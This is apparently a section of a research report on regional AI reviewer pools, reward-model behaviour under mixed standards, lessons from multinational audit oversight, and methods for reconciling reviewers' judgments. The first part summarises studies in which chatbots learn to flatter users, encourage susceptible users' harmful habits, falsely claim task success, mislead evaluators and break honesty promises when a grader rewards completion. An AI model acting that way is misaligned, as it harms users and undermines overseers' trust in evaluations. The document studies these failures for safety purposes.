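A gap between reviewers' standards could make a model less safe in two ways. If the reward model cannot detect whose standard applies, it may learn a compromise that gives high scores to answers the stricter reviewers would reject. If the system in training can detect who will judge it, it may learn to give each group the answers that group approves of, including harmful ones. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, but not with reviewers from different regions.

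### A compromise between two standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the first effect with the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments described earlier, which they had partly relabelled to hide the standard behind each judgment. They trained one reward model on judgments of which reply was more helpful and honest, one on judgments of which was less harmful, and one on both sets combined.

They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. In a second test, they used ordinary requests to check how often each reward model favoured the reply that people had found more helpful.

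| Judgments used for training | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A refusal gives the user little help, so the reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher about half the time. The model trained only on harmlessness rarely did, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model gives each reply a single score that has to fit both sets of judgments. A harmful reply gains points for being helpful and loses points for being harmful, and in a quarter of the pairs the harmful reply still scored higher.

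The reviewers who made the two sets of judgments differed in their instructions, not their region. Because they were answering different questions, the gap between them was probably wider than one between two sites that share a guideline. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reviewers who interpret the same instructions differently may in effect be pursuing different objectives. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so 25.1% is not the rate at which a finished chatbot would give harmful answers.

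### Scoring answers with a range

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range should be wide where reviewers' standards conflict. In one version it is a bell curve with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers answer a to answer b is:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

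Φ is the standard function for converting a position on a bell curve into a probability. Training adjusts the averages and widths to fit the reviewers' choices. A second version drops the bell curve and estimates the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores.

The developer then ranks answers by a cautious score near the bottom of each answer's range, set so that the answer has only a 1% chance of scoring lower. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by average would put the harmful answer first, and the formula predicts that 62% of reviewers would choose it. But its cautious score is about −2.0, compared with −0.2 for the safe answer, so the safe answer ranks higher.

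With the ten-score version, cautious ranking cut the share of harmful preferences from 25.1% (47 pairs) to 13.4% (25 pairs), while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. With the bell-curve version, it cut the share to 20.3%. The improvement came from the cautious ranking rather than from predicting a range of scores, because ranking by average score in the ten-score version gave 32.1%, worse than an ordinary reward model.

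The ranges can also help a developer detect mixed standards without knowing who judged what. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. In the bell-curve version, that share was 89% for helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined. A low share does not show whether reviewers have different values, follow different guidelines or are careless.

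Cautious scoring also gives the strictest reviewers the most influence. If one site objected to any discussion of contraception, scores for answers on the subject would vary widely, and cautious scoring would mark those answers down for users everywhere. That may be acceptable if it prevents dangerous answers, but it would also spread one site's taboos or mistakes.

### Learning whose approval is easy to win

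Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open chatbot, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations from 1 to 10. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom sixteenth.

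| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to continue a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking system fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, and will enjoy it in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

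In these runs, every user could be won over by bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The chatbot saw notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

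Williams and colleagues tried adding existing safety data to the training set, but this hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the set. They also tested four variants of a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering helped in some settings, but no variant was best in all of them. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

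### Why average scores hide the problem

If a chatbot misbehaves only with the 2% of users who are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two with such users on average, and about one sample in eight would include none. Standard safety tests are even less likely to find the problem, because their questions usually lack the details that trigger the behaviour. After training with 2% susceptible users, the therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. Adding safety data made the harmful chatbots score better on these tests but didn't fix the behaviour.

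OpenAI had a similar problem with averages in a real product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within four days. The company doesn't report that the model singled out particular users, so the case supports only the concern about averages, not the one about targeting.

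### Hidden and visible differences

The same mix of people can produce either effect, depending on whether the model can distinguish between them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others decide who was at fault.

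Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had blamed. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish posters at fault from those who were not, but it had become more willing to side with any poster. The increase was only slightly smaller for at-fault posters who asked for honesty (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points).

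Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model that had information about what each user wanted. These versions sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault. With everyone else, these versions sided with at-fault posters less often than the original model did.

A small group therefore seems to matter little while it is hidden from the model and much more once the model can recognise it. If Zhang and colleagues' trend holds for small groups, hidden validation-seekers making up 2% of users would raise the overall figure by less than one point. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the chatbot could recognise the susceptible 2%, and being few did not protect them.

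### From simulated users to paid reviewers

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid reviewers are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general, but these are still a danger. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

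When reviewers chat with the model themselves, their messages reveal something about them. Dividing the work between pools by language, as NVIDIA and Meta largely do, can also indicate which pool a reviewer belongs to, and dividing it by topic can provide a weaker clue. The model would only need to learn that one kind of answer earns more reward in one language than in another, not that contractors exist.

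The clue that identifies susceptible users may not need any obvious meaning. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify susceptible users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users in these experiments were susceptible, which made the task easier than if only 2% had been. Zhang and colleagues found no targeting when they marked user types with an arbitrary tag, but they tried this in only one run, and training in that run had settled into a different pattern.

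A model can learn to treat harmful requests very differently depending on how they are written if the rewards differ. In a deliberately artificial experiment, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) rewarded a model for answering harmful requests written in one style and penalised it for answering harmful requests written plainly. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% for requests in the rewarded style but barely changed for plain requests.

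### Do models adapt to their evaluator?

There is evidence that some models act on what they believe their evaluator wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its automated grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

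The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader apparently grew during training. But the grader was a computer program, and the researchers had taught the model what the program rewarded. A model would have to infer a human reviewer pool's preferences from the rewards it received.

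Models do not adapt to every detail about a person. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and no model's rate varied by more than 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. This may be because ordinary training never rewarded different answers for beginners and experts.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers three models and 12 languages other than English, reports that the language a model writes in shapes its advice about dealing with other people. These differences could come from the text the models originally learned from rather than from reviewers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines open models at successive stages of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, which plays a secondary role. A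 developer that finds its model too agreeable in one language therefore cannot assume that the reviewers for that language are responsible.

### What this implies for regional pools

Applying these experiments to regional pools is an inference. It holds only if the model has a clue to which pool is judging, such as a different language for each pool, and one pool rewards answers that the others would reject.

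Differences in values seem unlikely to make one pool of reviewers reward plainly dangerous answers. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users rewarded encouragement of drug use and theft, which trained reviewers in any country would probably reject. Reviewers in different regions disagree mostly about borderline content, so their differences are more likely to make a model somewhat more permissive about such content in one language. That could be a legitimate local standard or a safety problem, depending on the content.

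Reviewers' mistakes are a more plausible cause of serious harm than their cultural differences. Suppose the reviewers for one language have too little time to check medical claims and tend to approve confident answers, while those for another language catch most errors. Training could then reward false medical advice in the first language only, and safety tests in English would not find it.

Telling the reward model which pool made each judgment would reduce the first problem, because the pool would no longer be hidden, but it could make the second worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns what individuals want also gains the means to manipulate them. A developer could give the pool's identity to the reward model and withhold it from the chatbot, but this would offer little protection when the language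 of the request already identifies the pool.

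## What does multinational auditing show about holding distant teams to one standard?

Financial auditors had to hold distant teams to one standard long before AI developers did. A multinational company publishes a single set of accounts for all its subsidiaries, which may keep their records in a dozen languages and legal systems. One audit firm signs an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable, but local firms often do much of the checking. Regulators later inspect some of these audits and publish how often they found serious faults, a kind of public record that AI review lacks.

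### From the lead auditor to the subsidiary and back

The audit of a multinational is called a *group audit*. The *lead auditor* signs the opinion, and *component auditors* examine individual subsidiaries. Component auditors often belong to the lead's network, such as Deloitte or KPMG, but the members of a network are legally separate firms, so the lead directs people it does not employ.

The international standard for group audits, ISA 600, makes the lead auditor responsible for the opinion, no matter how much of the work other auditors did. The lead has to direct and supervise these component auditors, review their work and decide whether it is enough. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has its own rules, which it strengthened for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

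Suppose the lead auditor of a British manufacturer is worried about a Brazilian subsidiary. The subsidiary's managers earn bonuses on annual sales, so they might record January's sales in December.

1. The lead decides that errors totalling £10 million would matter to readers of the group's accounts. It gives the Brazilian auditor a lower limit of £2 million and asks to hear about any error above £100,000.
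2. It sends written instructions to test sales near the end of the year, along with the subsidiary's own checks on delivery dates. The component auditor confirms that it is independent of the company and has the staff to do the work.
3. The component auditor compares a sample of December invoices with delivery records, and finds £600,000 of goods that left the warehouse in January.
4. It reports the error, the likely cause and anything it could not do as instructed.
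5. The lead questions the component auditor, reads some of the files, asks the company to correct the accounts, and considers whether other subsidiaries have the same problem.

The lower limit in the first step allows for errors that add up. An error of £600,000 is too small to matter to the group, but if 20 subsidiaries each recorded that much too early, the total would be £12 million. Random errors in both directions would largely cancel out. But if the component auditors all missed the same kind of error, the group's accounts could be badly wrong even though every subsidiary was within its limit.

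A component auditor may also fail to do what the lead asked. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes a component team that did not test the right controls over matters the lead had named in its instructions. The lead might not learn this from a report saying that the work was complete, and would have to read the files to find out.

Regulators now criticise lead auditors more often for how they follow up on component auditors' work than for the instructions they give. *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), covers the six largest audit networks. It lists 12 findings that a lead auditor had not paid enough attention to its involvement in component auditors' work, and 3 that the lead had planned the group audit badly or given poor instructions. In 2021 the figures were 7 and 10. These numbers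 are small, and not every regulator supplied them, but they suggest that writing the instructions has become easier than following up.

When inspectors checked how group audits were handled, they found faults in only 5% of cases, compared with 22% for accounting estimates. The true rate for group audits may be higher, because inspectors could record a component auditor's poor test of sales as a fault in auditing revenue instead.

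### What inspectors find

In the 2025 survey, inspectors found at least one significant fault in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies, or 35%. The rate was 47% in 2014, when IFIAR began to track it. It fell to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since. The networks have agreed to aim for 24% by 2027.

A finding means that the auditor fell significantly short of auditing standards, though the accounts may still be correct. A content moderator who approves a post after reading half of it makes a similar mistake, even if the rest is harmless.

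The survey is a poor basis for comparing countries because each country's regulator uses its own inspectors. IFIAR warns that rates can vary for reasons unrelated to audit quality. The PCAOB's figures are better because one regulator inspects both American firms and foreign firms that work on the audits of US-listed companies. The main measure is the percentage of inspected audits with a deficiency so serious that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

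The table compares the American and foreign members of the same six networks. The figures for 2025 and the final foreign figure for 2024 come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Year of inspection | US members | Foreign members |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34% | 35% |
| 2024 | 26% | 24% |
| 2025 | 13% | 26% |

American and foreign members had almost the same rate in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the American rate halved, while the foreign rate rose slightly. Whitehouse (2015) reported a striking earlier gap between foreign and American members' results, and that Deloitte's US firm had reduced its deficiency rate between 2011 and 2013 while its foreign affiliates did much worse.

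Deficiency rates differ more between foreign firms inside and outside the networks than between the networks' American and foreign members. In 2025, foreign firms outside the networks had a deficiency rate of 58%, more than twice that of foreign members. Shared methods and training may explain the difference, but the networks may also attract the better local firms and clients.

These figures are only indirect evidence about group audits. The PCAOB inspects both the audits that foreign firms lead and their work as component auditors, so the rates describe the firms' work overall rather than how well they follow a distant lead auditor's instructions.

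### How inspectors choose audits

None of these percentages measures the error rate across all audits, because inspectors mostly look where they expect problems. The regulators in the international survey choose what to inspect based on risk and do not draw representative samples (Ho, 2026, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*).

The PCAOB picks some audits at random and others for their risk, so its results give an idea of how much the selection method affects the reported deficiency rate. In 2024 it expected to report serious deficiencies in about 19% of the randomly chosen audits and 37% of those chosen for their risk. At those rates, a regulator that chose 80% of its audits by risk and the rest at random would report an overall rate of 33%. If it chose half by each method, it would report 28% for the same audit work.

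Randomly selected audits are the better guide to ordinary work. Their deficiency rate fell from 39% in 2023 to 19% in 2024, while the rate for risky audits hardly changed (40% to 37%). The reported rate is based mostly on risky audits, so ordinary audits could easily improve without much change in it.

Selection also complicates the comparison between countries. The PCAOB inspects the six large American firms every year but generally inspects foreign members only once every three years, so each year's foreign figure comes from a different set of firms. Samples from single firms can also be tiny. Ellis (2025) reports that PwC Canada had a deficiency rate of 43%, or three of seven audits. One fewer deficient audit would have reduced it to 29%.

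The PCAOB similarly warns in its *Non U.S. Firms Inspection Data* that inspection results do not assess all of a firm's work and that the reports are not meant as overall ratings.

### Do component auditors improve an audit?

Inspection rates cannot show whether using a component auditor makes an audit better or worse, so researchers have compared companies whose audits involved foreign firms to different degrees.

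Carson, Simnett and colleagues (2014), in *Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits*, used the fees that Australian companies disclose for their lead and component auditors. They found that component auditors improved audit quality as long as the lead did a substantial amount of the work, but that quality fell beyond a certain level of component involvement. This makes sense if local auditors contribute knowledge the lead lacks and the lead needs to do enough of the work itself to judge what they send back.

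Fees are an imperfect measure of who did the work. If a component auditor in India charges half as much per hour as the lead in Sydney, a third of the fees would pay for half the hours. So the point at which quality starts to fall may be different when measured in hours.

Downey and Bedard (2019), in *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, used PCAOB data on American multinationals and found that audit quality was lower on several measures when foreign auditors took part. These audits also took more hours, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the lower quality. The extra time may have gone into coordination, or the companies may have been harder to audit.

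One measure was restatements, in which a company later corrects its published accounts. The lead partner's characteristics, such as dependence on that client, affected restatements only when the whole team was American. When foreign auditors were involved, restatements were high regardless of these characteristics. This may be because a lead partner has less influence over people in other firms and countries, but the study did not test this directly.

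The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Carson and colleagues looked at how much of the work component auditors did, and found a benefit up to a point and harm beyond it. A comparison of audits with and without foreign participation groups together audits on both sides of that point. If many American groups were past it, foreign participation would look harmful on average even though a smaller amount would have helped. The results may also differ because the studies cover different countries with different rules.

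Neither study could assign auditors at random. A company with factories in 30 countries is more likely to need component auditors, and also more likely to have errors in its accounts whoever audits them. Researchers can adjust for size and complexity only as far as they can measure them.

Both studies also assess the audit of the whole group, which may hide what happens in individual subsidiaries. A local auditor who knows the language and tax law could improve a Brazilian subsidiary's accounts. The group's accounts could still be worse if the local auditor's warnings didn't reach the lead auditor, or if nobody noticed that several subsidiaries had the same problem. Studies of subsidiaries and studies of whole groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about local auditors and both be right.

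Downey and Bedard also found that shared knowledge and experience did more to help lead and component auditors work together than scripting the work in advance or keeping communication channels open. A script covers only the problems its writer expected. Someone who has worked on similar audits is more likely to recognise an unexpected problem and know that the lead would want to hear about it.

### When the inspectors' standard may have moved

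Inspection results can also change because the inspectors have changed. The deficiency rate the PCAOB reported for the American firms of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, and people disagree about why.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for each firm. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025.

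| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |

The firms say their audits got better. EY attributed its result directly to investing $1 billion in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, similarly credits the profession's commitment to continuous improvement.

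A sceptical article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) examines whether the regulator has instead become more lenient. By its calculation, chance would produce so large a fall for the four firms only about once in 14,000 times. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. The once-in-14,000 estimate makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it treats the inspected audits as random draws. A change in how the PCAOB chose audits to inspect could also have lowered the rate.

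The article presents political pressure as a possible explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final report, and both processes are confidential. In 2025 all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026 the dates ranged from May 21 to July 22, as the official notice by the PCAOB (2026) confirms. According to the article, which labels this as speculation, some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, which would have delayed their reports.

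The timing counts against part of this theory. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said in September 2025 that early inspections were already finding fewer serious flaws than in 2024. The fall therefore began before the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. However, the political pressure also predates him. Canadian Accountant reports that Botic's predecessor left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman. Rates have also been low before, and in 2020 inspectors found deficiencies in only 2 of 53 Deloitte audits.

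In the same year, the rate fell from 52% to 18% at the larger American firms outside the networks, from 53% to 32% at smaller ones, and from 76% to 58% at foreign firms outside the networks. These rates would probably not have fallen so far if the board had protected only the most powerful firms. But the rate for foreign network members rose by two points, when it should have fallen too if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. Neither explanation fits all the figures well, and Jha quotes Logothetis as saying that the PCAOB is still trying to identify the causes.

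To test whether the audits improved or the inspectors' standard changed, a single team could inspect audit files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the original findings. If the team found similar numbers of deficiencies in both sets, the original inspectors' standard had probably changed. If it found far fewer in the later set, the audits had probably improved. The two sets would have to be equally difficult, so the team should choose both at random.

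The international survey may also show a shift in what regulators look for. Between 2024 and 2025, the percentage of audits with a fault in communication with the company's audit committee rose from 4% to 11%, while the percentage with a fault in the audit report fell from 8% to 3%. It seems more likely that at least some regulators changed what they looked for, or that a different mix of audits came up for inspection, than that auditors became worse at one duty and better at another within a year. IFIAR says that changes in how its members report have not significantly affected the results so far.

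Deficiency rates may soon become harder to compare over time. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis said in April 2026 that the PCAOB should use firms' own risk assessments to decide which clients and accounts need more scrutiny. This could help inspectors find problems sooner, but it would also change which audits they see and therefore what the deficiency rate measures.

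### What carries over to AI review

Like a lead auditor, an AI developer that hires reviewers through contractors writes instructions for people in other organizations, receives their conclusions, and is responsible for the result. In auditing, regulators now criticize the lead's follow-up more often than its instructions, and group audits seem to suffer when the lead does too little of the work. By analogy, a developer takes a risk when it leaves both the reviewing and the quality checks to a contractor, however good its guideline is. Its own staff would need to judge some of the same items to know whether the contractor's answers are good.

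The dispute over the Big Four also applies to reviewer pools. If a site's accuracy score rises from 80% to 92% in a year, its reviewers may have improved, or their checkers may have become more lenient. We couldn't tell which from the score alone, because it measures agreement with the checkers.

Other features of auditing don't carry over to AI oversight. Auditors are licensed professionals who can lose their right to practise, and a regulator can refer bad work for enforcement. An auditor may spend weeks on one subsidiary, while a content moderator may have only seconds for each post. No developer could supervise thousands of these decisions as closely as a lead auditor is supposed to supervise a component auditor.

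Auditors also have to keep a record of how they reached their conclusions. The PCAOB is reducing the time they have to complete this file after signing the report from 45 days to 14. An inspector can open the file a year later and see which invoices the auditor checked. Someone reviewing AI answers usually leaves only a label, which records the decision but not whether the reviewer read the whole answer or understood it. NVIDIA required a sentence or two from its reviewers, but that is still much less evidence than an audit file provides.

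The comparison with auditing works best for prescriptive guidelines. Whether goods left a warehouse in December does not depend on the auditor's nationality, and two auditors who disagree about it should keep checking until they know. Accounting also requires judgment, such as deciding what a failing factory is worth, and inspectors find the most faults in estimates. A group audit is the wrong model when a developer wants to know which answers people in different countries prefer, because the developer has no reason to make them all agree.

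One advantage of AI review over auditing is that a developer can send the same 500 answers to reviewers in five countries and compare their judgments directly, at a tiny fraction of the cost of five audits. A company has little reason to pay two firms to audit the same subsidiary just to see whether they agree, so researchers have to infer audit quality from fees, restatements and inspections.

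## What makes distant reviewers more consistent, and when should their differences be kept?

A developer that finds a gap between two sites would normally start by rewriting the guideline, because that takes less effort than retraining hundreds of people. A detailed guideline greatly increased agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. No other remedy has evidence of so large an effect, though a guideline can only cover the cases its writers thought of.

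### Guidelines with decided cases

One way to fill the gaps is to add borderline cases, each with the decision and the reason for it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a version of this that borrows from the way courts use precedents:

1. Software finds past cases whose wording resembles the new one.
2. The reviewer marks which of them are similar enough to count as precedents.
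3. The decisions in those precedents determine the decision in the new case.

The study recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 from two demographic groups, and compared precedents with ordinary written rules. In four of the five groups, binding precedents made decisions significantly more accurate, by 16 to 23 percentage points, where accuracy meant matching the answers already on record for that group. Reviewers who read the same cases but decided for themselves did not improve significantly in any group, so adding a long appendix of examples to a guideline may help less than its writers hope.

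Precedents also carry old mistakes forward. If each site builds its own archive, decisions could diverge between sites while each site stays consistent with its own past. Distant sites would therefore need a common archive and someone with the authority to overrule a bad precedent.

### Joint training sessions

In a joint session, reviewers from several sites judge the same items separately, then compare answers and discuss the items they disagreed on. Someone then decides each disputed item and adds the decision to the guideline. Afterwards, the reviewers should judge new items, because agreement on the discussed ones may only show that they remember the answers.

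The evidence for training is weaker than the evidence for guidelines. OpenAI's researchers agreed much more on comparisons they had discussed, and shared experience helped distant auditors work together, but neither finding comes from a controlled test of training sessions. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes trained reviewers who chose the dictionary sense of 116 words in sentences. Their agreement ranged from very high for some words to no better than chance for others. Training evidently cannot make reviewers agree on a distinction that the definitions leave unclear.

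### Reference items

A developer can mix reference items, whose answers it has decided in advance, into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are. Comparing each reviewer's answers with the developer's shows how often the reviewer flags items that break the rules and how often they flag items that don't.

These rates are rough unless the test is long. A reviewer who gets 80 of 100 reference items right could have a true accuracy of about 72% to 88%. With 400 items, the range would still be 76% to 84%.

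Reference items also test reviewers only on the content they include. Obvious items identify inattentive reviewers but miss differences over borderline content. On a question of value, a high score shows only that a reviewer agrees with whoever set the answers.

### How many shared items does a check need?

Shared items don't need answers set in advance, because the developer compares the sites with each other. For example, the developer might want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if one site flags 20% of items and another 25% (the *power* of the check), and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the sites are really the same.

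If each site judges its own random sample of the same material, the number of items per site is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flagging rates and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The constant 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.8416 sets the power at 80%. The result is (1.1575 + 0.4961)² / 0.0025, or about 1,094 items per site.

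If both sites judge the same items, the calculation uses d, the share of items on which they differ:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.8416 × √(d − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With d = 0.15, this is (0.7591 + 0.3232)² / 0.0025, or about 469 items. The sites would disagree on about 70 of them, and the stricter site would have flagged roughly 47 of the 70.

Sharing items helps because an unusually bad batch raises both sites' flagging rates equally. It saves fewer items when the sites agree less. If they differed on 30% of items, the check would need about 940 items, and if their judgments were unrelated, sharing would save nothing. Small gaps take many items to detect in either case. To distinguish flagging rates of 20% and 22%, each site would need about 6,500 separate items.

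Both formulas treat the judgments as independent, which they aren't when a few people make all of them. Suppose five reviewers judge the items at each site, and each reviewer's flagging rate typically differs from the site's average by 5 percentage points. Two sites with identical standards would then show a gap of 5 points or more about one time in nine, however many items they judged. Spreading the items over more reviewers makes such gaps less likely.

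### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

Once a developer knows each reviewer's error rates, it can correct for them. Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example, which works as follows if the task is to find harmful posts and 20% of posts are harmful:

| Reviewer | Flags harmful posts | Flags harmless posts | Judgment on this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Flag |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Flag |
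| 3 | 90% | 20% | Pass |

A harmful post would receive these three judgments with probability 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and a harmless one with probability 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80. Weighting these by how common each kind of post is gives 0.00975 and 0.0768. The chance that the post is harmful is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three reviewers flagged it.

The error rates can be estimated with or without reference items. Working on errors in patient records, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that the formula for combining the judgments is the same in both cases.

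Suppose reviewers A, B and C all judge the same 100 posts, and C is stricter than the others. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess. This makes 24 posts harmful and 76 harmless.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates from that guess. A and B each flagged 22 of the 24 harmful posts and 3 of the 76 harmless ones. C also flagged 22 of the 24, but 20 of the 76.
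3. Use these rates to calculate the chance that each post is harmful, as in the previous example.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting a post with a 69% chance of being harmful as 0.69 of a harmful post and 0.31 of a harmless one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who flagged the post | Posts | Chance it is harmful, first round | Chance it is harmful, final |
|---|---|---|---|
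| All three | 18 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| A and B | 2 | 95% | 92% |
| A and C, or B and C | 4 | 69% | 42% |
| A alone, or B alone | 6 | 7% | 3% |
| C alone | 20 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Nobody | 50 | 0% | 0% |

In the end, the method estimates that C flags 29% of harmless posts, while A and B flag about 6%. It therefore gives C's flags less weight and rates the four posts that C and one colleague flagged as probably harmless, although the majority vote was to flag them. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here the 69% takes six rounds to fall below 50%.

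*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several reviewers judge the same items and probably have different biases. It also describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the reviewer's ability and how easy the item is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease))

A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only half the time on an item with an ease of 0. A mistake on a very hard item is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer's ability.

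### When the correction removes a real difference

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every item has one true label. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that all disagreement then looks like unreliability. C might be the only one of the three who recognises a local slur. In that case, the 20 posts that C alone flagged would all be harmful, but the method gives each of them a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

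The method also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls its key assumption. Reviewers at one site who learned the same misreading of a rule violate this assumption. If A and B trained together and C works elsewhere, the method will count A and B's shared mistake as evidence of accuracy.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a model with a separate true label for each group of reviewers. It treats each answer as either the group's true answer or a careless one, and estimates how often each reviewer gives each kind. They tested it on simulated data with 150 reviewers, 20% of them from a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups' opinions diverged on more items, the older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, became steadily worse at recovering the minority's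 view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of reviewers' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that allows only one true label.

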